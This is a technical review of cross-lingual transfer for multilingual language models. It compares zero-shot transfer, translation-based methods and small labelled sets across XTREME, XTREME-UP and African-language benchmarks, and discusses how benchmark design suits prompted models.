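Transfer from one language to another can work much better than transfer in the opposite direction. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* tests all pairings of nine languages on labelling each sentence of an abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-generating model, transfer from Japanese to Chinese had an average F1 over the five labels of 0.642 on a scale from 0 to 1, while transfer from Chinese to Japanese had 0.451. No measure of distance between languages can predict this difference, because the distance is the same in both directions.

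English was a stable source language with all four models, and Japanese was a strong one. French and Russian were among the weakest. The paper attributes the asymmetry between transfer directions to differences in how well the model handles each language, but the labels are probably also a cause. Only four of the 24,649 sentences in the Chinese data are labelled as background, so a model fine-tuned on Chinese can hardly learn that label, which Japanese abstracts do use. Missing one of the five labels could lower the score by up to 0.2, which is about the difference between transfer from Chinese to Japanese and the reverse.

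English also had the most training data, with 20,000 abstracts compared to 8,366 in Japanese and 434 in Indonesian. This may explain some of its stability, though French had 11,210 abstracts and still transferred badly.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, show that differences in training set size can distort comparisons between multilingual and English fine-tuning. Their main task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the bank of the river" and "the bank closed at noon". XLM-R fine-tuned on many languages at once seemed to have an advantage on one of the main datasets, but it had learned from 122,400 examples, while the version fine-tuned on English had learned from 15,100. When Goworek and Dubossarsky gave each version 8,750 examples, average accuracy on the two main datasets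 fell by 5.0 points for the multilingual version and 0.6 points for the English version.

They also removed the test language from the multilingual training data, so both sides of the comparison were zero-shot. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy. Guessing would get half right. The Hindi and Chinese training sets had fewer than 8,750 examples.

| Test language and dataset | Fine-tuned on English | On many languages, without the test language | On the test language |
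|---|---|---|---|
| German (XL) | 69.3 | 67.6 | 74.1 |
| French (MCL) | 84.1 | 79.0 | 73.7 |
| French (XL) | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Hindi | 79.9 | 76.6 | 88.9 |
| Chinese (MCL) | 78.4 | 78.3 | 70.8 |
| Chinese (XL) | 76.2 | 72.2 | 69.4 |

English beat the mixture of languages in every row, although sometimes by very little. On one of the French datasets, it beat training on French by ten points. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the English examples are better and that XLM-R was pretrained on more English. The result did not hold for a version of LLaMA, a larger model that generates text. For that model, mixing languages helped more, and German was the best single language to train on.

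These results favour English and those of Turc and colleagues mostly do not, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the training language. Goworek and Dubossarsky equalised the number of examples but not their quality, because different teams had built the datasets with different methods. Turc and colleagues used the same examples in every language, which required translating them. Avoiding both problems would require equally careful annotators to write the same number of examples in each language.

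People wrote TyDi QA's questions in each language, so the original data can be compared with its translation into English. Fine-tuning the fully trained mT5 on the original Arabic questions gave an F1 score 9.6 points higher across six other languages than fine-tuning it on their English translation. With Finnish, the original questions gave a score 2.1 points lower than the translation.

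## Does transfer do better than machine translation?

The language of the training data matters less to a team with a good machine translation system. To classify Swahili reviews, the team can translate each review into English and give it to a model trained only on English (translate-test), or translate the English training data into Swahili and train a model on it (translate-train). Like zero-shot transfer, both methods need only English labels. Zero-shot transfer is therefore useful only where it is more accurate or cheaper than translation, and comparing multilingual models only with each other cannot show that.

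Researchers rarely made the full comparison. Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi (2023), in *T3L*, observed that others treated translate-test mainly as a baseline, and many papers left it out. Early results had been discouraging on XNLI, where XLM-R's developers found that translate-test did worse than both zero-shot transfer and translate-train. But it gave the best results on XCOPA and did well on question answering in XTREME's own 2020 baselines.

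Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, trace part of this disagreement to the translations. Most researchers used the translations supplied with each dataset, which varied in quality. In translate-test, RoBERTa scored 76.8 on XNLI with the official translations and 79.9 with translations from a newer model. On XCOPA, the official translations gave the higher score, by 3.0 points. The newer translation model raised translate-train scores on XNLI by only 0.2 points, or 1.0 with a more varied way of generating the translations. Weak translation models had therefore lowered translate-test scores more than translate-train scores.

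### Translate-test with a better translator

Artetxe and colleagues compared the methods on six classification tasks. Three (XNLI, PAWS-X and XCOPA) appear in XTREME or XTREME-R. The others are MARC (predicting the star rating of an Amazon review), XStoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a short story) and EXAMS (multiple-choice questions from school exams). They translated with NLLB, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each classifier five times with different seeds and used the last checkpoint each time, so they did not need a development set to choose one. They left Quechua and Haitian Creole out of XCOPA because NLLB does not support Quechua and XLM-R does not support Haitian Creole.

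In translate-test, the classifier trains on English written by people but labels English produced by a machine. To reduce this mismatch, Artetxe and colleagues translated the English training data into the target languages, then fine-tuned NLLB to turn the translations back into the originals. This raised RoBERTa's XNLI score from 79.9 to 80.8 when NLLB translated sentence by sentence, and to 83.8 when it translated the premise and hypothesis together. Translating them together probably helps NLLB preserve the words they share.

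The other remedy is to add back-translated English to the training data, much as Artetxe had done for XNLI in 2020. With the ordinary NLLB as translator, this raised the XNLI score to 85.2. Back-translation also helped on MARC, whose reviews are not translations, so the gain does not depend on translated test sets. Using both remedies raised the XNLI score to 85.9, only 0.7 points higher than back-translation alone, so they mostly fix the same problem.

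The table gives average accuracy over languages. The translate-test rows use both remedies, and DeBERTa is a newer English-only encoder.

| Model and method | XNLI | PAWS-X | MARC | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | EXAMS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, zero-shot | 80.1 | 87.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 36.0 | 69.6 |
| XLM-R, translate-train | 84.3 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 67.6 | 86.7 | 35.2 | 70.9 |
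| XLM-R, translate-test | 84.6 | 89.3 | 58.8 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 35.0 | 70.8 |
| RoBERTa, translate-test | 85.9 | 89.3 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 36.4 | 72.9 |
| DeBERTa, translate-test | 86.7 | 90.3 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

With XLM-R as the classifier, translate-train and translate-test score about the same on average. Translate-test does better overall because it can use an English-only model, which is usually better at English than a multilingual model of the same size. The advantage is clearest on XCOPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, where DeBERTa with translate-test scored 13.7 points above XLM-R with translate-train and 12.2 above zero-shot XLM-R. XLM-R gained nothing on XCOPA when the questions were translated into English, so the whole lead comes from the better English models.

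On MARC, using DeBERTa instead of XLM-R improved translate-test by only 0.4 points, leaving it 1.6 points behind translate-train. A stronger model's extra knowledge evidently helps little in judging whether a review is positive, and the translation loses some of the tone.

The comparison favours translate-test in one respect, because it includes no multilingual model as strong as DeBERTa. On XNLI, Microsoft's T-ULRv6 scored 86.1, almost the same as DeBERTa's 86.7. T-ULRv6 has 4.6 billion parameters, compared with about 3.6 billion for DeBERTa and NLLB combined. The study also covers only classification. In part-of-speech tagging or finding names, translate-test must match each label to the right word of the original sentence, which adds errors.

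### Where each method loses accuracy

XTREME reports the transfer gap as one number per task. Artetxe and colleagues split the loss in performance into five parts and argue that each method is affected by only some of them.

| Cause of the loss | Zero-shot | Translate-train | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation loses information | no | no | yes |
| Translated text differs from original text | no | yes | yes |
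| The multilingual model represents English less well than an English-only model | yes | yes | no |
| It represents the target language less well than English | yes | yes | no |
| Its vectors for the two languages are poorly aligned | yes | no | no |

They estimate the parts from English data alone. Let A(x, y) be XLM-R's accuracy after fine-tuning on version x of the training data and testing on version y of the test data. The versions are the original English (o), its translation into the target language (t), and that translation turned back into English (b). A*(o, o) is the accuracy of RoBERTa, the English-only model, on the original data. Then:

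- information lost = [A(o, o) − A(b, b)] / 2
- difference between original and translated text = [A(b, b) − A(o, b)] / 2
- weaker English = A*(o, o) − A(o, o)
- weaker target language = A(o, o) − A(t, t) − information lost
- misalignment = A(t, t) − A(o, t) − difference between original and translated text

The first two formulas divide by two because text b has gone through the translator twice. The last two subtract the damage caused by translation, so that it does not count against the model.

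In an invented example with Swahili as the target language, RoBERTa scores 90 in English and XLM-R scores 88. XLM-R scores 84 when trained and tested on back-translated English, and 80 when trained on the original English and tested on the back-translation. On the Swahili translation, it scores 82 after training on Swahili and 76 after training on English. Weaker English, information loss, and the difference between original and translated text each lower the score by 2 points, while weaker Swahili and misalignment each lower it by 4. In total, translate-test would lose 4 points, translate-train 8, and zero-shot transfer 10.

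Artetxe and colleagues made these estimates for 15 target languages, from German and Dutch to Oromo and Uyghur. Translation did the most damage to multiple-choice science questions, which contain technical terms and answer options too short to translate without context. It did little damage to XStoryCloze, whose sentences are short and simple. Weaker English caused the largest loss on XStoryCloze and no loss on MARC, which fits the results in the table of scores. The difference between original and translated text was largest on XNLI, where the two remedies had helped most.

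Misalignment was small on most tasks, but the loss from a model being worse at the target language grew sharply for languages with little text. A large transfer gap on XTREME for a language like Oromo may therefore be due more to the model's weak Oromo than to a failure to transfer the task from English.

The estimates come from one fine-tuning run per language instead of five. Halving the round-trip loss also assumes that translating into Oromo is as easy as translating out of it. If translating into Oromo is harder, the method overstates how much information translate-test loses, because translate-test translates only into English.

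### Answering directly or through English

Large models that write text can do many tasks from a prompt, a written description of the task, without fine-tuning. A user can prompt such a model in Swahili or translate the prompt into English first. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023) reports that models consistently did better when they first translated the input into English themselves. But in *Breaking the Language Barrier* (2024), Intrator and colleagues found that Google's PaLM2-L did better with untranslated prompts in 94 of 108 languages. According to the trade publication Slator, translation worked consistently better in seven languages, all with little digital text, including Bambara, Tigrinya and Cusco Quechua.

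More recent results also depend on how much text is available in a language. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests DeepSeek-v3.1 on Global-MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions translated from English. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tests Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on easy maths problems translated by the much larger GPT-4.1. The table gives accuracy for the languages both studies cover, with prompts in the original language and in English translation.

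| Language | General knowledge, DeepSeek-v3.1: direct | Through English | Maths, Qwen3-4B: direct | Through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 32.5 | 84.8 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | 8.5 | 78.4 |

Translation made a large difference in Swahili and Yoruba and a much smaller one in Chinese. The direct Korean score of 36.1 probably results from a fault in the test. Wu and colleagues attribute it to a lack of Korean training text, but Llama-3.3-70B's similar Korean score of 36.7 rose to 77.6 with a different native-language prompt. Without Korean, translation's average advantage across the languages Wu and colleagues tested falls from 9.2 points to 4.9.

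Translation also helps with some languages that have plenty of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that translating Romanian claims into English raised the accuracy of a Llama model from 17.9% to 50.5%, still far below its 80% on English claims. A Qwen model improved only from 34.2% to 42.6%. Translation may not help models trained on more languages. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), it helped most models match claims to earlier fact-checks, but Command R+, which was trained on more languages, did better with the original text.

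Whether translation helps also depends on the task. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on several XTREME tasks. On XNLI, translating the whole prompt beat prompting in the original language in nine of 11 languages. In question answering, prompting in the original language did better in ten of 11. In Russian, F1 was about 0.65 with the original passage and 0.17 with the translated one. When the passage is translated, the model answers in English, and that answer then has to be translated back and match the wording of the original. Translating some parts of the prompt and leaving others, such as the passage, in the original language often worked best. But Mondshine and colleagues picked the best of 24 combinations for each language after seeing the results, so their gains are an upper limit. Translation's disadvantage on question answering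 may be shrinking, since DeepSeek-v3.1 averaged 87.1 on XQuAD through English and 86.7 directly.

Direct prompting outperforms translation most clearly on questions about local life. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions about customs, rules and everyday situations in 14 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.5% correctly in the original languages and 36.4% in English translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses cultural cues. The model could also search the web, and the English questions may have led it to less useful pages. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports the same pattern for factual questions in Chinese and Korean, even with Llama 3 models that mostly replied in English.

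The choice of test therefore affects which method looks better. If a test was translated from English, as Global-MMLU was, translating its questions back roughly restores their original wording, which can't happen with questions first written in Korean. So translation's lead on Global-MMLU may overstate how much it helps someone asking their own questions in Bengali, though this effect seems unlikely to explain a gain of 70 points in Yoruba maths.

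Reasoning models complicate the choice because they often reason in English even when the question is in another language. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found that such models were generally more accurate when they reasoned in English than in the question's language, especially on harder questions. When the models reasoned in English about maths problems, however, translation mistakes caused 77% of the wrong answers for languages with little text and 30% for languages with a lot, as judged by another model. These are shares of the errors, so English reasoning can still be more accurate overall, but a model can make translation mistakes without being asked to translate.

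### The cost of translating

Translate-test requires a translation every time someone uses the system. In Kang and Kim's tests, translating every question roughly doubled the cost per question, from $0.0019 to $0.0039. They then trained Qwen3-4B to call the translator only when it was likely to need it. For each training question, they sampled four answers with a translation and four without. If translation raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, correct answers that used the translator earned a slightly higher reward than those that did not. Otherwise, they earned a slightly lower one. The trained model translated 20% of questions and averaged 54.4% over four tests, compared with 55.4% for translating everything and 44.9% for translating nothing. It cost less than the original model without translation, partly because its reasoning was shorter.

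Translate-train requires translation only once, before fine-tuning. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues object that it needs a separate classifier for every task and language, but Artetxe and colleagues trained one XLM-R per task on all the translations together. However, translated data is not always the best substitute for labels in the target language. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (Fehle, Hellwig and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding opinions in restaurant reviews in seven languages. Large models transferred best after fine-tuning on several other languages, and smaller ones after fine-tuning on English sentences with some key words replaced by words in the target language.

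When Jauregi Unanue and colleagues put a translator in front of their XNLI classifier, average accuracy rose from 63.0 to 67.4, and accuracy on Thai rose from 53.8 to 69.8. Neither method worked for Greek, which neither the translator nor the multilingual model covered. Accuracy on Greek was 33.6 with translation, no better than guessing, and 35.8 without it.

For languages with very little text, building a translator may still be easier than teaching a large model the language. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) trained one for Inuktitut, spoken in northern Canada, on the records of Nunavut's legislature, news articles and children's books. Using it to translate multiple-choice questions into English raised GPT-5's accuracy by 11.5 points over asking in Inuktitut, and GPT-4o's by 14.6. GPT-5's own translations into English scored 14.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a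 reference translation, against 32.8 for the purpose-built translator.

A multiple-choice test requires translation in only one direction. Someone who wants an answer in Inuktitut also needs the reply translated back, and the purpose-built system scored only 16.3 in that direction. Many languages have neither such a system nor the paired text to train one. *Ibom NLP* (2025) reports extremely low scores for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two other models when translating into the languages of Akwa Ibom state in Nigeria, and only slightly better scores when translating from them.

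## Should a benchmark assume that a language has no labelled data?

A common practical defence of XTREME's zero-shot rule is that languages with little text and no labels would gain most from transfer. The XTREME-R paper also gives a scientific defence, that a zero-shot score measures how much a model has learned about a language before anyone trains it on a task.

In *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning*, Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues (2020) separated the same two arguments in a related debate about whether models should learn without parallel data. They accepted the scientific argument, because such experiments isolate what a model can learn from plain text. They rejected the practical argument, because languages with plenty of plain text and no translations hardly exist. A collection of translated religious texts already covered 343 languages, whereas only 307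 languages had a Wikipedia, nearly half of them with fewer than 10,000 articles.

XTREME admits only languages with enough text for pretraining, and a language whose speakers have written 30,000 Wikipedia articles probably has someone who can label a hundred sentences. Hu and colleagues cite "an abundance of in-language data" for the two word-labelling tasks as a reason for not trying translation on them.

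### What a zero-shot score measures

Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, tested the scientific defence indirectly. They fine-tuned mBERT and the smaller XLM-R model on English for tagging, finding names, XNLI, XQuAD and dependency parsing. A dependency parser identifies which word each word depends on grammatically. In "She reads old books", for example, it should attach "old" to "books". They then correlated the scores in other languages with each language's grammatical similarity to English and with the amount of its text in pretraining. The table gives the Pearson correlations for mBERT.

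| Task | Grammatical similarity to English | Amount of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Tagging | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Finding names | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| XNLI | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| XQuAD | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The last column largely agrees with what Hu and colleagues found for Wikipedia size, while the first suggests that tagging depends mostly on grammar. On XNLI, mBERT's accuracy was 13.5 points lower in Russian than in English and 13.6 points lower in Chinese, although Russian is more closely related to English. In Hindi it was 21.3 points lower.

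The correlations cover only 11 to 14 languages per task, and closeness to English is hard to separate from amount of text, as with Wikipedia size. For XLM-R, similarity in sound systems predicted the scores better than similarity in grammar on every task except XNLI. A model that reads only text can't use sounds, so that measure must reflect something else. The results by language also probably contain a copying error, since the figures for Hindi and Hebrew are identical for both models on all three tasks that include both languages.

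Lauscher and colleagues then continued the fine-tuning with a few labelled sentences in each target language. The table gives averages over the target languages. For parsing, the score is the percentage of words attached to the right word. For finding names, it is word-by-word accuracy, which is much higher than F1 because most words are not names.

| Task and model | No target-language examples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
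|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, mBERT | 53.0 | 66.7 | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| Parsing, XLM-R | 48.6 | 65.6 | 74.1 | 83.3 |
| Tagging, mBERT | 67.2 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| Tagging, XLM-R | 65.5 | 80.7 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Finding names, mBERT | 79.3 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| Finding names, XLM-R | 85.4 | 88.1 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| XNLI, mBERT | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| XNLI, XLM-R | 73.3 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 75.8 |

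Adding ten labelled sentences in the target language raised tagging accuracy by 13 to 15 points. For parsing, tagging and name recognition, Lauscher and colleagues had kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the layers on top. If they did the same with the extra sentences, the pretrained layers gained no new information about the language, and the classifier only got better at using the vectors they already produced. In that case, the zero-shot score had understated how much information those vectors contained.

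Zero-shot testing also favoured the slightly worse model. Without target-language examples, mBERT was 4.4 points ahead of XLM-R on parsing and 1.7 ahead on tagging, where XLM-R's accuracy fell to 27% in Chinese and 19% in Japanese. With 1,000 examples, XLM-R was marginally ahead on both tasks. A zero-shot score therefore depends on both knowledge of the language and alignment to English.

The scientific defence holds up better for XNLI, where even 1,000 target-language examples added only about two points. Most of the model's accuracy there depends on the English labels. When Lauscher and colleagues skipped English and fine-tuned mBERT directly on 1,000 target-language pairs, it averaged 40.2 instead of 68.2. For tagging, skipping English made no difference with 100 or 1,000 sentences, so anyone with a hundred tagged sentences doesn't need transfer from English.

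### What labels cost

The gains were largest for languages distant from English and those with little pretraining text, where zero-shot transfer had done worst. From published annotation prices, Lauscher and colleagues estimated that labelling 1,000 sentences would cost $73 for tagging, $60 for names and $280 for parsing, and that labelling 1,000 XNLI pairs would cost $10. Some of these prices come from English crowdsourcing, so labels in Thai or Swahili may cost more. Choosing the longest sentences to label gave the best results for tagging and parsing, but long sentences take longer to annotate.

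Hedderich, Adelani and colleagues (2020) studied three African languages, Hausa, Xhosa and Yoruba, in *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models*. When a model had already been fine-tuned on English news, adding ten labelled sentences in the target language raised its F1 for finding names by at least ten points over the zero-shot score. They called the zero-shot setting interesting as a method, but thought a small training set was far more useful in practice. English training did not help with sorting headlines by topic, possibly because the African datasets had categories such as "Nigeria" and "Africa" that the English one lacked.

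Annotators took about a minute per sentence to label names and six seconds to choose a headline's topic. Native speakers also wrote rules that label text automatically, such as by matching words against lists of names from Wikidata or looking for the Hausa words for "day" and "month". For Yoruba names, 100 hand-labelled sentences combined with such rules did about as well as 400 hand-labelled ones. This saved about five hours of labelling, while the date rule took half an hour to write and the lists took little work. Topic rules were less worthwhile because they took 2.5 hours per dataset, in which one annotator could have labelled about 1,500 headlines by hand, more than the whole Yoruba training set of 1,340.

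### Eight hours per language

*XTREME-UP* (Ruder, Clark and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every language can have a few labelled examples. The benchmark covers 88 under-represented languages and nine technologies. Five help people get text into or out of a computer: speech recognition, recognising the text in scanned books, autocomplete, converting between scripts, and translation from English. In one autocomplete example, the input is the Nigerian Pidgin text "make I just dey go back to my papa hou" and the correct completion is "house". The other four are question answering, finding the passage that answers a question, finding names, and semantic parsing, which turns a request such as "wake me at 8 am" into a command with a time attached.

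For each task and language, the training set holds only what a trained annotator could label in eight hours. If one example takes m minutes, the cap is

n = 480 / m.

Translating a sentence takes four minutes, so 480 minutes of work gives each language 120 training sentences. The table compares this number with the average number of examples the benchmark supplies per language.

| Task | Minutes per example | Examples in eight hours | Average supplied |
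|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.2 | 2,400 | 2,647 |
| Scanned pages | 44.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Autocomplete | 0.3 | 1,600 | 1,850 |
| Converting scripts | 2.7 | 177 | 120 |
| Translation | 4.0 | 120 | 120 |
| Questions, passage in the same language | 3.0 | 160 | 426 |
| Questions, passage in English | 3.0 | 160 | 361 |
| Finding names | 0.3 | 1,600 | 1,401 |
| Semantic parsing | 2.0 | 240 | 273 |

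Rounding explains the small differences, but not those for question answering, where 426 examples would take 21 hours. Some of these examples may be unanswerable questions that the designers paired with passages automatically. The estimates also leave out training the annotators and checking their work. Estimates of labelling speed vary. Hedderich and colleagues measured a minute per sentence, and at that speed eight hours would yield 480 sentences with labelled names instead of 1,600.

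Teams may use any amount of labelled data in well-resourced languages. Ruder and colleagues discourage them from translating that data with an existing translation system, because such a system has usually been trained on far more parallel text than an under-represented language is assumed to have. Under this rule, much of the translate-train work behind the top XTREME entries would need special justification.

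The overall score averages only the under-represented languages, so a good English result no longer raises it. The number of languages still varies widely by task, with 77 in speech recognition, nine in semantic parsing and seven for scanned pages. As in XTREME, a language counts as covered if it appears in at least one task.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

Ruder and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 and ByT5, two models with 580 million parameters each. ByT5 reads text as bytes instead of word pieces. For each task, they fine-tuned each model once, on the data from all languages together. They also prompted Flan-PaLM, a model with 62 billion parameters, with an English instruction and five examples in the target language.

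| Task | Measure | mT5 | ByT5 | Flan-PaLM, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | character errors (lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.2 | 23.2 |
| Converting scripts | character errors (lower is better) | 37.6 | 14.6 | 77.4 |
| Autocomplete | right word among three suggestions | 12.7 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
| Translation | overlap in character sequences | 22.5 | 26.9 | 32.1 |
| Question answering | F1 | 59.7 | 71.4 | 22.9 |
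| Finding names | F1 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 12.9 |
| Semantic parsing | exact match | 21.8 | 37.5 | 0.1 |

The fine-tuned models did better in every comparison except translation. In speech recognition, the models only corrected the output of another system, whose error rate was already about 9%. Flan-PaLM's corrections increased that error rate.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had hundreds or thousands of examples per language, while Flan-PaLM had five. Only 22% of Flan-PaLM's pretraining text was in languages other than English, compared with 94% for the fine-tuned models, so part of its failure may come from limited pretraining in the tested languages.

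Later comparisons are less one-sided. *IndicGenBench* (2024) reports that, with larger versions of Google's PaLM 2, prompting matched fine-tuning on question answering in Indian languages, although fine-tuning still produced better summaries. In *Ibom NLP*, prompted models given enough examples beat a fine-tuned encoder at sorting sentences by topic in four minority languages of Nigeria. Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 examples translated into these languages better than the best fine-tuned system (31.6 against 26.6 on character overlap), but both scores are poor, and the fine-tuned systems were small.

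Fine-tuned models are still better than prompted ones at finding names in text. *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.91 for a fine-tuned Marathi encoder and at most 0.70 for prompted models, including Gemini and Llama 3.3. The prompted models marked too many words as names, but they seem to have received no examples, and examples make a large difference. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), the F1 of Llama 3.1-70B on one dataset of names rose from 42.4 with no examples to 53.2 with ten and 68.5 with 500. Fewer examples fit in a prompt in under-represented languages, because models split the text into more pieces.

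The 2023 result therefore no longer holds in general, though it still does for labelling words. In *AfroBench*, Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of tasks in African languages. They found that prompted models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often scored lower on average than fine-tuned ones, even with the best of five prompts for each model. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better than these prompted ones, so the gap may be smaller now.

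Prompted models still do better in English. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that all the models it tested did better in English than they did on average across 14 African languages, although Gemini 2.0 came close to its English result when sorting Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic texts by topic. *IndicParam* (2025) reports that no model, including GPT-5, scored above 53% in Bodo or Santali, two languages of India.

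Models can also rank differently on under-represented languages. According to *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), some models, such as Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B, do well on a standard multilingual retrieval test but poorly on XTREME-UP's task of finding English passages for questions in 20 under-represented languages.

### Who chooses the languages and tasks

XTREME chooses its 40 languages from the 100 largest Wikipedias, but the size of a language's Wikipedia is a poor guide to how many people speak it. The benchmark includes Estonian, with about a million speakers, but not Hausa, with 63 million. It has only three languages from sub-Saharan Africa (Afrikaans, Swahili and Yoruba) and none native to the Americas. XTREME-UP raises the African number to 29, but it also has no language native to the Americas, and it omits Quechua and Haitian Creole, which XTREME-R had included.

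*Ibom NLP* traces part of the shortage of text in African languages to colonial schooling, which encouraged only a few languages, a practice that governments continued after independence. Nigeria has more than 500 languages, but research has mostly dealt with four. Ibibio has about 3.7 million speakers, but at the time of the study it was missing from Google Translate and the standard multilingual test sets. Over four months, the *Ibom NLP* team translated 3,009 sentences into Ibibio and each of three other languages, with a team that included linguists who speak them.

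The availability of data also determines which tasks a benchmark includes. Ruder and colleagues criticise XTREME, XGLUE and XTREME-R for favouring tasks that already had data, regardless of how useful they were to speakers. For their own benchmark, the designers, nearly all of whom worked at Google, chose technologies that speakers of well-resourced languages already use widely. That is a better criterion, but it is still based on what speakers of other languages use, and Ruder and colleagues acknowledge that some communities need help with documenting or reviving a language.

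### Transfer between African languages

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, builds datasets with speakers of the languages. Adelani, Neubig and colleagues (2022), in *MasakhaNER 2.0*, had three native speakers per language label names in news text in 20 African languages. Their choice of languages depended on which volunteers they could find, so availability limits community projects too. Ruder and colleagues later dropped the Fon and Hausa parts from XTREME-UP because of annotation problems.

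Adelani and colleagues used the data to test XTREME's choice of English. They fine-tuned a separate version of mDeBERTaV3, a multilingual encoder, to recognise names in each of 42 languages, and tested every version on the 20 African ones. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Target language | Fine-tuned on English | On the best other language | On the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 24.5 | 83.7 (Zulu) | 90.8 |
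| Shona | 37.1 | 77.5 (Zulu) | 96.0 |
| Zulu | 44.7 | 82.1 (Xhosa) | 88.6 |
| Yoruba | 40.4 | 50.3 (Hausa) | 88.3 |
| Swahili | 87.9 | 88.7 (German) | 94.6 |
| Average of 20 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 87.3 |

The best source language beat English by 14 points on average. Almost half of that gain comes from Xhosa, Shona and Zulu, where the capital letter of a name comes after a prefix, as in "isiZulu". A model that has learned from English that names start with a capital probably misses such names. Without these three languages, the average gain is about nine points.

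Finding the best source also required labelled test data in the target language. Lin and colleagues' ranking method predicts a source without such labels. Its top choice scored 64.2, achieving about half of the possible gain. The most useful clues were geographical distance and the number of names shared by the source and target datasets, since news from neighbouring countries mentions the same politicians and cities. These clues may help little with a task such as inference.

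A developer who needs to find names in one of these languages can do better than zero-shot transfer from English with less than a day of labelling, provided that someone who speaks the language has the time. With 100 labelled sentences, which take about half an hour to label at the pace Adelani and colleagues report, a model scored below 50. With 500, which take about two and a half hours, it scored above 75.

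## Does the XTREME design still work for models that are prompted?

Hu and colleagues designed XTREME for models that are fine-tuned before testing. Most people now use a large text-generating model as released and describe the task in a prompt. Researchers still call some tests "zero-shot", but the meaning has changed. For mBERT, the term meant that fine-tuning included no labelled examples in the test language, while for a prompted model it means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. The model's score would still count as zero-shot even if its developer had trained it on thousands of labelled Swahili pairs.

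Fehle and colleagues report both kinds of score in their study of restaurant reviews. In their simplest task, a model decides which of 12 topics, such as food, a sentence mentions. The table averages their F1 scores over Czech, German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Russian.

| Model | Labelled examples from the study | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, fine-tuned | about 7,000, all in the six other languages | 66.8 |
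| mBERT, fine-tuned | a training set in the target language | 75.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | none | 67.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 50 in the prompt | 75.2 |

The first and third scores are nearly equal, but they measure different things. mBERT's score measures how well training on the task in six languages transfers to a seventh, which is a looser test than XTREME's, where the training is in English alone. Gemma's score reflects everything Google used to train it, which may include labelled reviews. The review datasets are older than the models, and Fehle and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models were trained on them.

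### What testers no longer control

The table compares the strict form of XTREME's conditions with what someone testing a prompted model can expect.

| XTREME | Prompted model |
|---|---|
| Every team teaches the task with the same English examples | The developer chooses the examples and their languages |
| The model sees no labelled examples in the target language | Only the developer knows |
| Teams disclose what they used for pretraining | Most developers disclose little |
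| Teams choose their settings on English data | Testers choose the wording and language of the prompt |
| The model has not seen the test questions | The questions and answers may be in the training text |

XTREME's organisers also relied on trust for most of these conditions. A team that fine-tuned mBERT could at least follow them, but someone who prompts a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, cannot.

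*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* audits 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. None of the eight closed models came with a breakdown of its training text by language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A reader cannot tell from this how much Swahili the model was trained on, or whether XNLI was one of the public datasets.

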